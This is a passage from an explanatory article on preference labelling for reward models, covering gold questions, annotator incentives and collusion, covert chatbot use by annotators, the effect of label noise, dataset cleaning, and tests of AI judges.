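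The Prolific experiment compared realistic gold questions with attention checks. Each of the 90 annotators chose the safer of two responses in seven ordinary pairs and two gold questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. In one gold question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media, and only one of the responses discouraged this. Half the annotators saw the gold questions unchanged, while the other half saw them with an added sentence that told them which response to select. Everyone knew that the task contained a check and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right.

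| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy here is measured on the seven ordinary pairs. The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the gaps differ by only about 4 points. With seven items per person and 45 people per group, the margin of error would be more than 10 points even if half of each group had passed.

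Some of the added instructions also conflicted with the task. In the example about the ex, the instruction told annotators to select the response that explained how to humiliate someone. A careful annotator who kept choosing the safer response would have failed, which might partly explain the smaller gap.

Because everyone had the same chance of a bonus, the experiment tested how well gold questions identify good annotators, not whether a bonus improves their work. Two questions are too few to base much pay on, since someone who guessed would win the bonus a quarter of the time. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

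### Saying what others will say

A score based on agreement gives annotators a reason to set their own judgement aside. Suppose an annotator knows that the guideline favours the curt, correct answer in the medicines pair, but expects 70% of colleagues to choose the warm one. The annotator would match a colleague 70% of the time by choosing the warm answer, but only 30% of the time by following the guideline. An audit creates the same temptation if the annotator knows the reviewer's preferences.

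Annotators may also settle their differences in meetings. For the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products. One described choosing which of two responses better fitted the guidelines. Other raters then judged the same cases, and those who disagreed met to reach a consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

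Suppose one rater follows the guideline 75% of the time and a quieter colleague 85% of the time. If they judge independently, they agree on 67.5% of pairs. If they discuss their labels and the first rater always gets their way, agreement rises to 100% and the colleague's accuracy falls to 75%. The project team can still learn from the discussion if they keep the labels from before it and calculate agreement from those.

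The account of bullying comes from one worker, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the group. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google replied that suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, conformity among raters would affect Google's assessment of its products more directly than it would affect the products.

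Rapid changes to the rules make dissent riskier. The same worker said guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Another, Rachael Sawyer, said responses that had been unacceptable in 2024 became permissible in 2025. Bansal saw guidelines from April 2025 that let a model repeat a user's hate speech but not generate its own. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added exceptions for cases where public benefits substantially outweighed the harm.

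An annotator who flags such a response may be following last year's rule, objecting to the new one or correctly spotting a case it doesn't cover. If annotators lose money for every mismatch, their safest course is to copy the reviewer's latest verdict and say nothing. The company then loses objections that could have improved the guideline. Appen restores scores after a successful challenge, which makes objecting less risky, but annotators still risk losing the time it takes.

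### Paying for informative labels

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest reports when nobody has the correct answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed one, called peer prediction, in 2005. It pays people for how well their report predicts a colleague's report, rather than for matching it.

Suppose annotators are flagging unsafe responses. An annotator who notices a problem expects a colleague to flag the response only 40% of the time, because the problem is easy to miss. An annotator who sees no problem expects a colleague to flag the response 10% of the time. If the project paid annotators for matching a colleague's label, the one who noticed the problem would expect to earn more by labelling the response "safe", because that label would match 60% of the time.

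Under peer prediction, the project treats a flag as a forecast that the colleague has a 40% chance of flagging the response, and "safe" as a forecast of 10%. It then pays for the accuracy of the forecast, for example by

payment = 1 − (forecast − colleague's label)²

where the colleague's label is 1 for a flag and 0 for "safe". The annotator who noticed the problem now expects 0.76 for flagging it and 0.67 for calling it safe. One who saw no problem expects 0.91 for "safe" and 0.82 for a flag. Both earn more by telling the truth, as long as their colleagues do too.

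The project has to know the 40% and 10% in advance, and annotators have to share those expectations. A bigger weakness is that annotators can all agree to say "safe" every time, and each would then earn 0.99, more than honest annotators do.

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed this in 2013 by comparing labels across several items. In a simple version, two annotators' score is how often they agree on the same items minus how often one's labels match the other's for different items. The table assumes that the better response and the longer response each appear on the left half the time.

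| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same items | Agreement on different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently with 80% accuracy | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always pick the left-hand response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, guessing and always picking the same side earn nothing, and no other equilibrium pays annotators more than full effort and honest reports. But the model leaves out easy-to-check clues that vary from item to item, such as length. Annotators who coordinate on such a clue can earn more than honest ones, and they don't need to talk to each other if the clue is obvious enough.

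A shared preference has the same effect. If everyone else picks the warm answer whenever warmth and accuracy conflict, an annotator who follows the guideline never agrees with them on those pairs and earns −0.50. Peer prediction can reward annotators for reading the responses, but a rule-based project still needs some gold questions or audits to tie the payments to the guideline.

### Spotting tests and avoiding hard items

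Gold questions have the opposite weakness, because they test whether annotators follow the guideline only if annotators can't recognise them. Suppose 100 of an annotator's 1,000 items are gold questions. If the annotator spots all 100 and answers them correctly but guesses on the rest, the score is 100%, while only about 55% of all the labels are correct. Annotators who compare their items can find gold questions more easily, since many annotators see the same gold question but few see the same ordinary item. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of such collusion in their paper on gold questions, and warn that a small stock of questions makes it easier. Blind audits of ordinary items would reveal the guessing.

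Annotators can also raise their scores by choosing what to label. Someone who is right 95% of the time on familiar topics and 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones would average 77.5% on an even mix, but 95% after skipping the unfamiliar half. Skipping can be legitimate, because a label that is only slightly better than a guess may be less useful than "I don't know". In 2016, Shah and Zhou proposed a payment scheme that encourages people to answer only when confident. A project that allows skipping has to send the skipped items to someone who can judge them, or it will collect labels mainly for easy items.

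Bansal, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google told contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater told Bansal that he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics although he had "no knowledge" of either. The rule stops people from avoiding difficult work, but unless the project uses the notes when it processes the ratings, guesses will count the same as informed judgements.

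Time limits have a similar effect. Another rater said that her limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and that she had to read, check and rate about 500 words or more in that time. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said that managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then questioned her productivity and told her to "just get the numbers done". Speed is easy to measure on every item, while a quality score covers only the items that someone checks. An annotator under pressure may therefore protect their job by working faster, even if their labels get worse.

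*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides some wider evidence of this pressure. It is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, and it lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways in which workers lack control over their work. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. These percentages measure workers' opinions, and the survey did not compare label accuracy under different time limits. They still suggest that the pace Bansal's interviewees described is not limited to one contractor.

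### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator can save even more time by asking a chatbot which response is better. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 2026) that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. Projects could involve more than 10,000 people, according to one of the documents. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

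Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts for AI training. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

Cox's evidence shows that dismissals happened, but not how common covert AI use is. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, describes a New Scientist investigation that found many paid trainers using chatbots against company rules. In 2023, Swiss researchers studied 44 online workers and estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Those workers were summarising medical abstracts, so the estimate can't be applied to preference labelling, where a chatbot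 saves less writing.

Annotators who secretly use AI could raise agreement while making labels worse. Suppose ten annotators label the same pairs. Six judge for themselves and follow the guideline 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The other four copy their answers from the same chatbot, which gives them all the same answer and follows the guideline 75% of the time. On average, the chatbot users match their nine colleagues 77% of the time, while those who judge for themselves match theirs only 67% of the time. A bonus for agreement would therefore go to the chatbot users, who did not judge the pairs themselves.

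The chatbot users would also do well on repeated items if the chatbot gave stable answers. They might pass gold questions too, particularly if a reward model had chosen the questions, because pairs that are easy for one AI model are likely to be easy for another. Saboteurs are much easier to catch. One worker, who told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, would fail many gold questions.

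A developer pays annotators partly to notice what its models get wrong. If annotators secretly use a chatbot that tends to favour long or flattering answers, that bias enters the training data as human judgement. If four annotators copy the same chatbot, their labels also look like four independent judgements. A developer that wanted AI labels could collect them openly, at lower cost, and would know which ones they were.

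It is hard to tell when an annotator has used a chatbot to choose preference labels, because a choice of A or B has no writing style. The reviewers Cox describes look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, but the first two clues exist only if annotators also write explanations. The reviewers' instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern. They also forbid telling annotators what looked suspicious, since that would help cheats avoid detection. This also makes it hard for honest annotators who write fluently or work quickly to defend themselves. A project could get better evidence from gold questions where the correct answer under its guideline differs from the one popular chatbots usually choose, though an annotator who pasted the guideline into the chatbot might pass those too.

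## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model, and the repairs

A reward model can learn a clear preference from surprisingly poor labels if the mistakes are random. Suppose careful annotators would choose the correct answer about the medicines 90% of the time, but lapses of attention flip a share ε (epsilon) of all labels. If p is the share for the correct answer without lapses, the share with them is

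p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Here (1 − ε)p is the share of labels that favour the correct answer and are not flipped, and ε(1 − p) is the share that are flipped from the wrong answer to the correct one. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The correct answer still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

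Flips increase the number of labels the developer needs. They multiply the distance between p and an even split by 1 − 2ε, and precision grows only with the square root of the number of labels. Measuring the preference equally well therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate. This rule works for close pairs, but for a pair as one-sided as this one the figure is nearer six, because so few clean labels would have been enough to settle it.

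| Labels flipped | Share for the correct answer | Reward gap | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100× |

More labels do not correct errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. If 60% of annotators forget the rule about high-stakes questions and choose the warm answer, its share in a sample of 100 labels will be about 60%, give or take 10 points. With 10,000 labels the margin shrinks to 1 point, so the reward model learns the wrong preference more reliably.

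A reward model can learn the wrong preference even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose accuracy and warmth conflict in 10% of pairs, and annotators choose wrongly on 70% of those pairs but never on the others. Only 7% of all labels are wrong, yet the model learns the wrong order whenever the two qualities conflict. Flipping 20% of labels at random would produce almost three times as many wrong labels without reversing any preference. Even a minority of annotators who lean the same way can distort the rewards, as the 40% who put warmth first did in the truth-and-warmth example.

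### How much noise hurts

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage by deliberately corrupting labels. They trained a reference judge on human comparisons and treated its choices as correct. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies, and the judge labelled them. The researchers flipped some of these labels, trained the small model on the result with DPO, and counted how often the judge preferred the small model's new responses to its old ones.

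When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is roughly what we would expect from the table, since the number of labels needed climbs steeply at high flip rates. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, where labels carry no information, the trained model lost to its earlier version more often than it won.

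Gao and colleagues flipped labels in three ways: completely at random, more often on close pairs, and by adding random error to the judge's scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, so they suggest that the rate matters more than the type. But none of these errors consistently favoured one kind of response, such as long or friendly ones, so the experiment can't show what a shared misreading of a guideline would do.

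They also report that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, which would put some projects near the steep part of the curve. That estimate counts any disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice, as noise, even on close pairs where the expert might choose differently on another day.

### Throwing labels away

Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate their confidence in each label on a nine-point scale. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but discarding them generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement rates did not help either.

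The label-flip formula suggests why. Suppose a project has 10,000 labels on close pairs, half from annotators who flip 15% of their labels and half from annotators who flip 35%. The average flip rate is 25%, so the labels are worth 10,000 × (1 − 0.5)² = 2,500 error-free ones. Dropping the weaker half leaves labels worth 5,000 × (1 − 0.3)² = 2,450, so the project would gain nothing by discarding half its data. If the weaker annotators flipped 45%, however, the full set would be worth only 1,600, and dropping their labels would help.

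Stiennon and colleagues did filter the labels they used to choose between finished reward models. They kept only labels given with enough confidence that they expected 80% to match the researchers' choices. Filtering makes more sense for testing than for training, because wrong labels in a test can make the better model look worse, and a test needs far fewer labels.

Choosing pairs that people agree on can also backfire. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each pair of video clips, 50 people chose the better example of the task, and the majority choice became the label. The researchers trained on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 with the lowest, or 100 picked at random. A score of 1 in the table means the figure did as well as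 one trained on the task's exact scoring formula.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 picked at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Reward models trained on the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than those trained on random pairs for standing and walking, and about as well for running. This is probably because people agree most on obvious pairs, and a reward model also has to learn about less obvious ones. With 50 votes, even a pair that splits people 60 to 40 gets the more popular label over 90% of the time. Agreement in this experiment therefore mostly measured how close the pairs were, and the result gives little evidence about whether to drop careless annotators. The experiment also used a simulated body and a single round of labels,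 not a language model.

In the full training runs, agreement between labellers rose from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet after the last round, figures trained on human labels fell behind those trained on labels from the scoring formula. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that one figure that people had trained to walk was running, because both its feet were off the ground at once.

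Filtering out pairs with close scores from the reference judge did help in some of Gao and colleagues' tests. When the errors were concentrated on such pairs, keeping only pairs with a confidence of at least 80% improved the trained model, although this discarded more than half the data. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made the model worse. When labels were flipped completely at random, filtering removed good and bad labels at the same rate, so it did not help. A real project would probably gain less, because it lacks the scores that define the correct answers.

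### Gains from careful curation

Two later projects report much larger benefits from cleaning. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated responses on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings were far apart. The project kept the three ratings that agreed most, had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. It also clarified how the guideline applied to edge cases, such as unclear prompts. It excluded about half of all annotations.

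Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, though keeping the most similar ratings would raise kappa whatever their quality. The reward model, trained on about 10,000 pairs, chose the better response 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger early dataset and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which had one annotator per response. A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), reached a kappa of 0.843 and a RewardBench score of 94.1%, but it also changed the training method.

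Better labels don't explain all of HelpSteer2's advantage, because its responses also came from stronger and more varied models than those in the original. The advantage was also smaller on wider tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models in the same way on dozens of public datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 63.6 and the one trained on the original HelpSteer scored 61.7, while one trained on an uncleaned mixture of all the datasets scored 68.9.

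Liu and colleagues then built their own collection from 40 million public preference pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of it, following a guideline specific to each item and using search engines and chatbots to verify facts. AI judges labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Reward models trained on these labels helped sort the rest. The table shows results from an early version of the dataset after eight rounds of the human-guided stage.

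| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncleaned pairs barely improved scores, but scores kept rising as the team added cleaned pairs.

A smaller experiment tested what the annotators needed. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators cleaned the pairs seeing only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had a description of each item, including its own guideline, and to 74.2 when they also used the full checking procedure with search engines and chatbots. The three groups of pairs had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before cleaning, so the 0.7-point gain from the item descriptions and guidelines could be chance, but the further 2.1-point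 gain from the full procedure is less likely to be.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, but it has a plausible explanation. Suppose half the annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, while both groups choose the answer with bullet points 55% of the time. The length preferences cancel out, leaving bullet points as the only feature that predicts the labels. A model trained on those labels would reward bullet points, even though neither group cared much about them.

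### Why the results differ

Cleaning removed different kinds of labels in these projects. Stiennon and colleagues had already trained their annotators to one standard and dismissed the weakest ones. Their remaining labels probably contained mostly random mistakes and close calls, so even a doubtful label was somewhat useful. The Skywork collection combined more than 40 sources with no shared guideline. Where those sources conflict, adding more of the same data does not resolve the conflict.

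The amount of data left over matters too. Stiennon and colleagues shrank a dataset that had been expensive to collect, while Liu and colleagues at Skywork had 26 million pairs left after cleaning and could reverse many bad labels instead of discarding the pairs. The tests also differed. Stiennon and colleagues checked their reward models against their own annotators' choices, while Liu and colleagues used benchmarks in which, by their own account, most pairs have a clearly better response. Such benchmarks may favour data labelled to a clean, uniform standard.

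On this reading, a project with one well-trained team would probably gain little from discarding labels, while a project that combines several suppliers or guideline versions could gain much more from finding where their standards conflict.

### More labels, weights and noise-tolerant training

The simplest repair for random error is to collect several labels per item. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the figure of about 78% that three labels should reach if annotators made independent mistakes and each researcher picked the better summary 84% of the time, as the researchers' agreement with one another suggests.

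Three labels also cost three times as much as one. On the same assumptions, a single annotator is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. By the label-flip formula, the majority label is worth only about 1.7 single labels. Labelling three different pairs once gives a reward model more information than labelling one pair three times, as long as the project has enough pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Extra labels are more useful for test sets and gold questions, where each answer has to be right.

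Majority voting makes systematic error worse. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the warm, incorrect answer, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time.

Weighting labels by each annotator's accuracy is a cheaper way to use imperfect annotators because it requires no new labels. In the earlier example, half the annotators flipped 15% of their labels and half flipped 35%. Weighting the labels in proportion to 1 − 2ε (0.7 for the better group and 0.3 for the weaker one) makes the 10,000 labels equivalent to 2,900 error-free ones instead of 2,500. This requires an estimate of each annotator's accuracy, which can come from gold questions or, if most annotators read the guideline correctly, from the Dawid-Skene method.

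Noise-tolerant training changes the loss and leaves the labels alone. One version applies the flip formula to the model's own prediction. If the model gives the correct answer a 90% chance and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, training compares the labels with 74% instead of 90%. The model can then fit the noisy labels while keeping the full reward gap of 2.20. The loss for a label also never exceeds −ln(0.2) = 1.61, which limits how much any single label can affect training.

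This correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed, and it depends on a good estimate of the flip rate. Working backwards from p′ gives

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the observed preference rate p′ is 0.74, correcting for a label-flip rate ε of 0.2 recovers the true rate of 0.90, but correcting for 0.25 gives 0.98 and a reward gap of 3.89. The correction also amplifies mistakes that annotators share. If 60% of annotators choose the warm answer because they forgot a rule, correcting for 20% random flips raises that figure to 67%.

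There is little evidence that changing the training method makes up for bad labels. Gao and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for straying from the original model, which did not help. They also tried more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the results got worse. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on Google's Gemma 2, and the one with the standard loss had the best average score. However, some of the alternatives were not designed for noisy labels, and Liu and colleagues warn against generalising from this one series. They also cite a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues that did better than the Bradley-Terry model when labels contained errors.

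### Relabelling with help from AI

Correcting a wrong label can be more useful than deleting the pair, because the pair stays in the dataset. In the Skywork experiment, human-guided filtering raised the average score by 6.8 points over uncleaned data, and reversing the rejected labels added another 4. When AI did all the filtering, reversing the rejected labels changed the score by only 0.3 points. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and AI alone apparently did not identify wrong labels accurately enough.

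Human checks support this. When Liu and colleagues used two reward models trained on human-checked labels, people agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With two older reward models, people agreed with 71% of the decisions to keep a label and 60% of the reversals, so four in ten reversals would introduce a mistake.

Which labels a project rechecks matters as much as who rechecks them. Projects commonly recheck the labels to which a trained reward model gives a low probability. That works for random slips. But if most annotators chose the warm answer whenever it conflicted with the correct one, the reward model would have learned to do the same, and the low-probability labels would be those of the few who followed the guideline. To find such errors, a project has to select pairs on which a particular rule decides the answer and have someone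 who knows the rule relabel them.

AI assistance makes this work much cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair cost them between $0.10 and $0.70. For planning, they suggest assuming 50 cents for a human-checked label, 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for automatically filtering a pair. At those prices, $50,000 would buy either 100,000 human-checked labels or a mix of 50,000 human-checked labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million automatically filtered pairs.

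To compare the methods, the team labelled its human-checked pairs again and counted how often the new labels matched.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the combined methods because the original annotators had also used AI tools. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models might do considerably better without help.

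### The Alternative Annotator Test

If AI labels cost a tenth as much as human labels, a team will want to know when it can stop paying people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test for this. It needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items that they have all labelled.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and treats the rest as the standard. For each item, it compares how well the AI's label and the omitted annotator's label match those of the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both. Suppose that, over 100 items, the AI does at least as well as the omitted annotator on 88, and the annotator does at least as well as the AI on 80. The AI leads by 8 percentage points, but the standard error is about 5.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

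Because AI labels are cheaper, the test also adds an allowance to the AI's lead. An allowance of 10 points raises the lead to 18 points, which is more than three standard errors, so the AI wins against this annotator. The test repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for multiple comparisons. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

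Many preference projects can't use this test, because they have hundreds of annotators who rarely label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this overlap. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and recalculates agreement. By default, the AI passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If people have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, for instance, alpha must stay at or above about 0.395. The result must also be statistically reliable, and about 100 items are often enough for that.

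With a standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. When Omar and colleagues counted the best of several prompts for each combination, 47% passed, but trying more prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Whether a judge passed depended strongly on the dataset, so passing on one task is a poor reason to trust it on another.

Both tests measure whether an AI agrees with the annotators. That suits opinion-based labelling and any project whose annotators already follow the guideline. But if nine of ten annotators have forgotten the rule about high-stakes questions, an AI that makes the same mistake would win against all ten in the original test, while an AI that followed the guideline would lose to the nine and fail. A rule-based project should therefore run the test with people who have shown on gold questions that they know the rules.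 Calderon and colleagues also describe a variant that compares the AI with a single expert.

### AI judges that are repeatable but unfaithful

An AI judge doesn't get tired and often gives the same label when asked again, but a repeated label can still be wrong, as it can with annotators. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small AI judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human scores.

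*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a rubric's wording or their own habits about numbers. It reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the rubric should reverse its numbers and give the same verdict. The table shows how often three of the seven judges still gave the same verdict on summaries.

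| Judge | Same rubric again | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than 2 points beyond ordinary variation in 30 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks. A project that chose its judge by repeatability would pick Gemma, even though its verdicts changed about four times as much as those of gpt-5.4 after subtracting ordinary variation. Most judges were steadier when checking a summary against its source than when assessing its coherence or relevance.

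Kim and colleagues suggest scoring every response with both scales and averaging the results. On three benchmarks with known answers, this improved accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, perhaps partly because averages produce fewer ties, but it doubles the amount of scoring. They did not test judges that choose directly between A and B, or people, who might also make mistakes when 1 is the best score. A judge could also misread a criterion for reasons unrelated to how it uses numbers.

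In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) also changed the meaning, by reversing either the response or the criterion so that the correct verdict should change. Judges often failed to change their verdicts reliably. The researchers could also partly predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric's wording alone. This predictability is less clearly a fault than failing to react to a reversed criterion, because nearly every response meets some criteria, such as being written in English.

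A stricter procedure reduces some of these problems. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) sets one interpretation of the rubric in advance, requires the judge to point to evidence in the text, and adjusts the judge's scores to the scale that human raters use. Removing any of these steps made the results worse.

A project can run a similar check on its own guideline before handing work to an AI judge. It can show the judge the medicines pair twice, once with the real trade-off rule and once with a rule that puts warmth first. A judge that follows the guideline should choose the curt answer under the real rule and the warm one under the altered rule. If it chooses the same answer both times, its labels don't depend on the rule, even if they are consistent.
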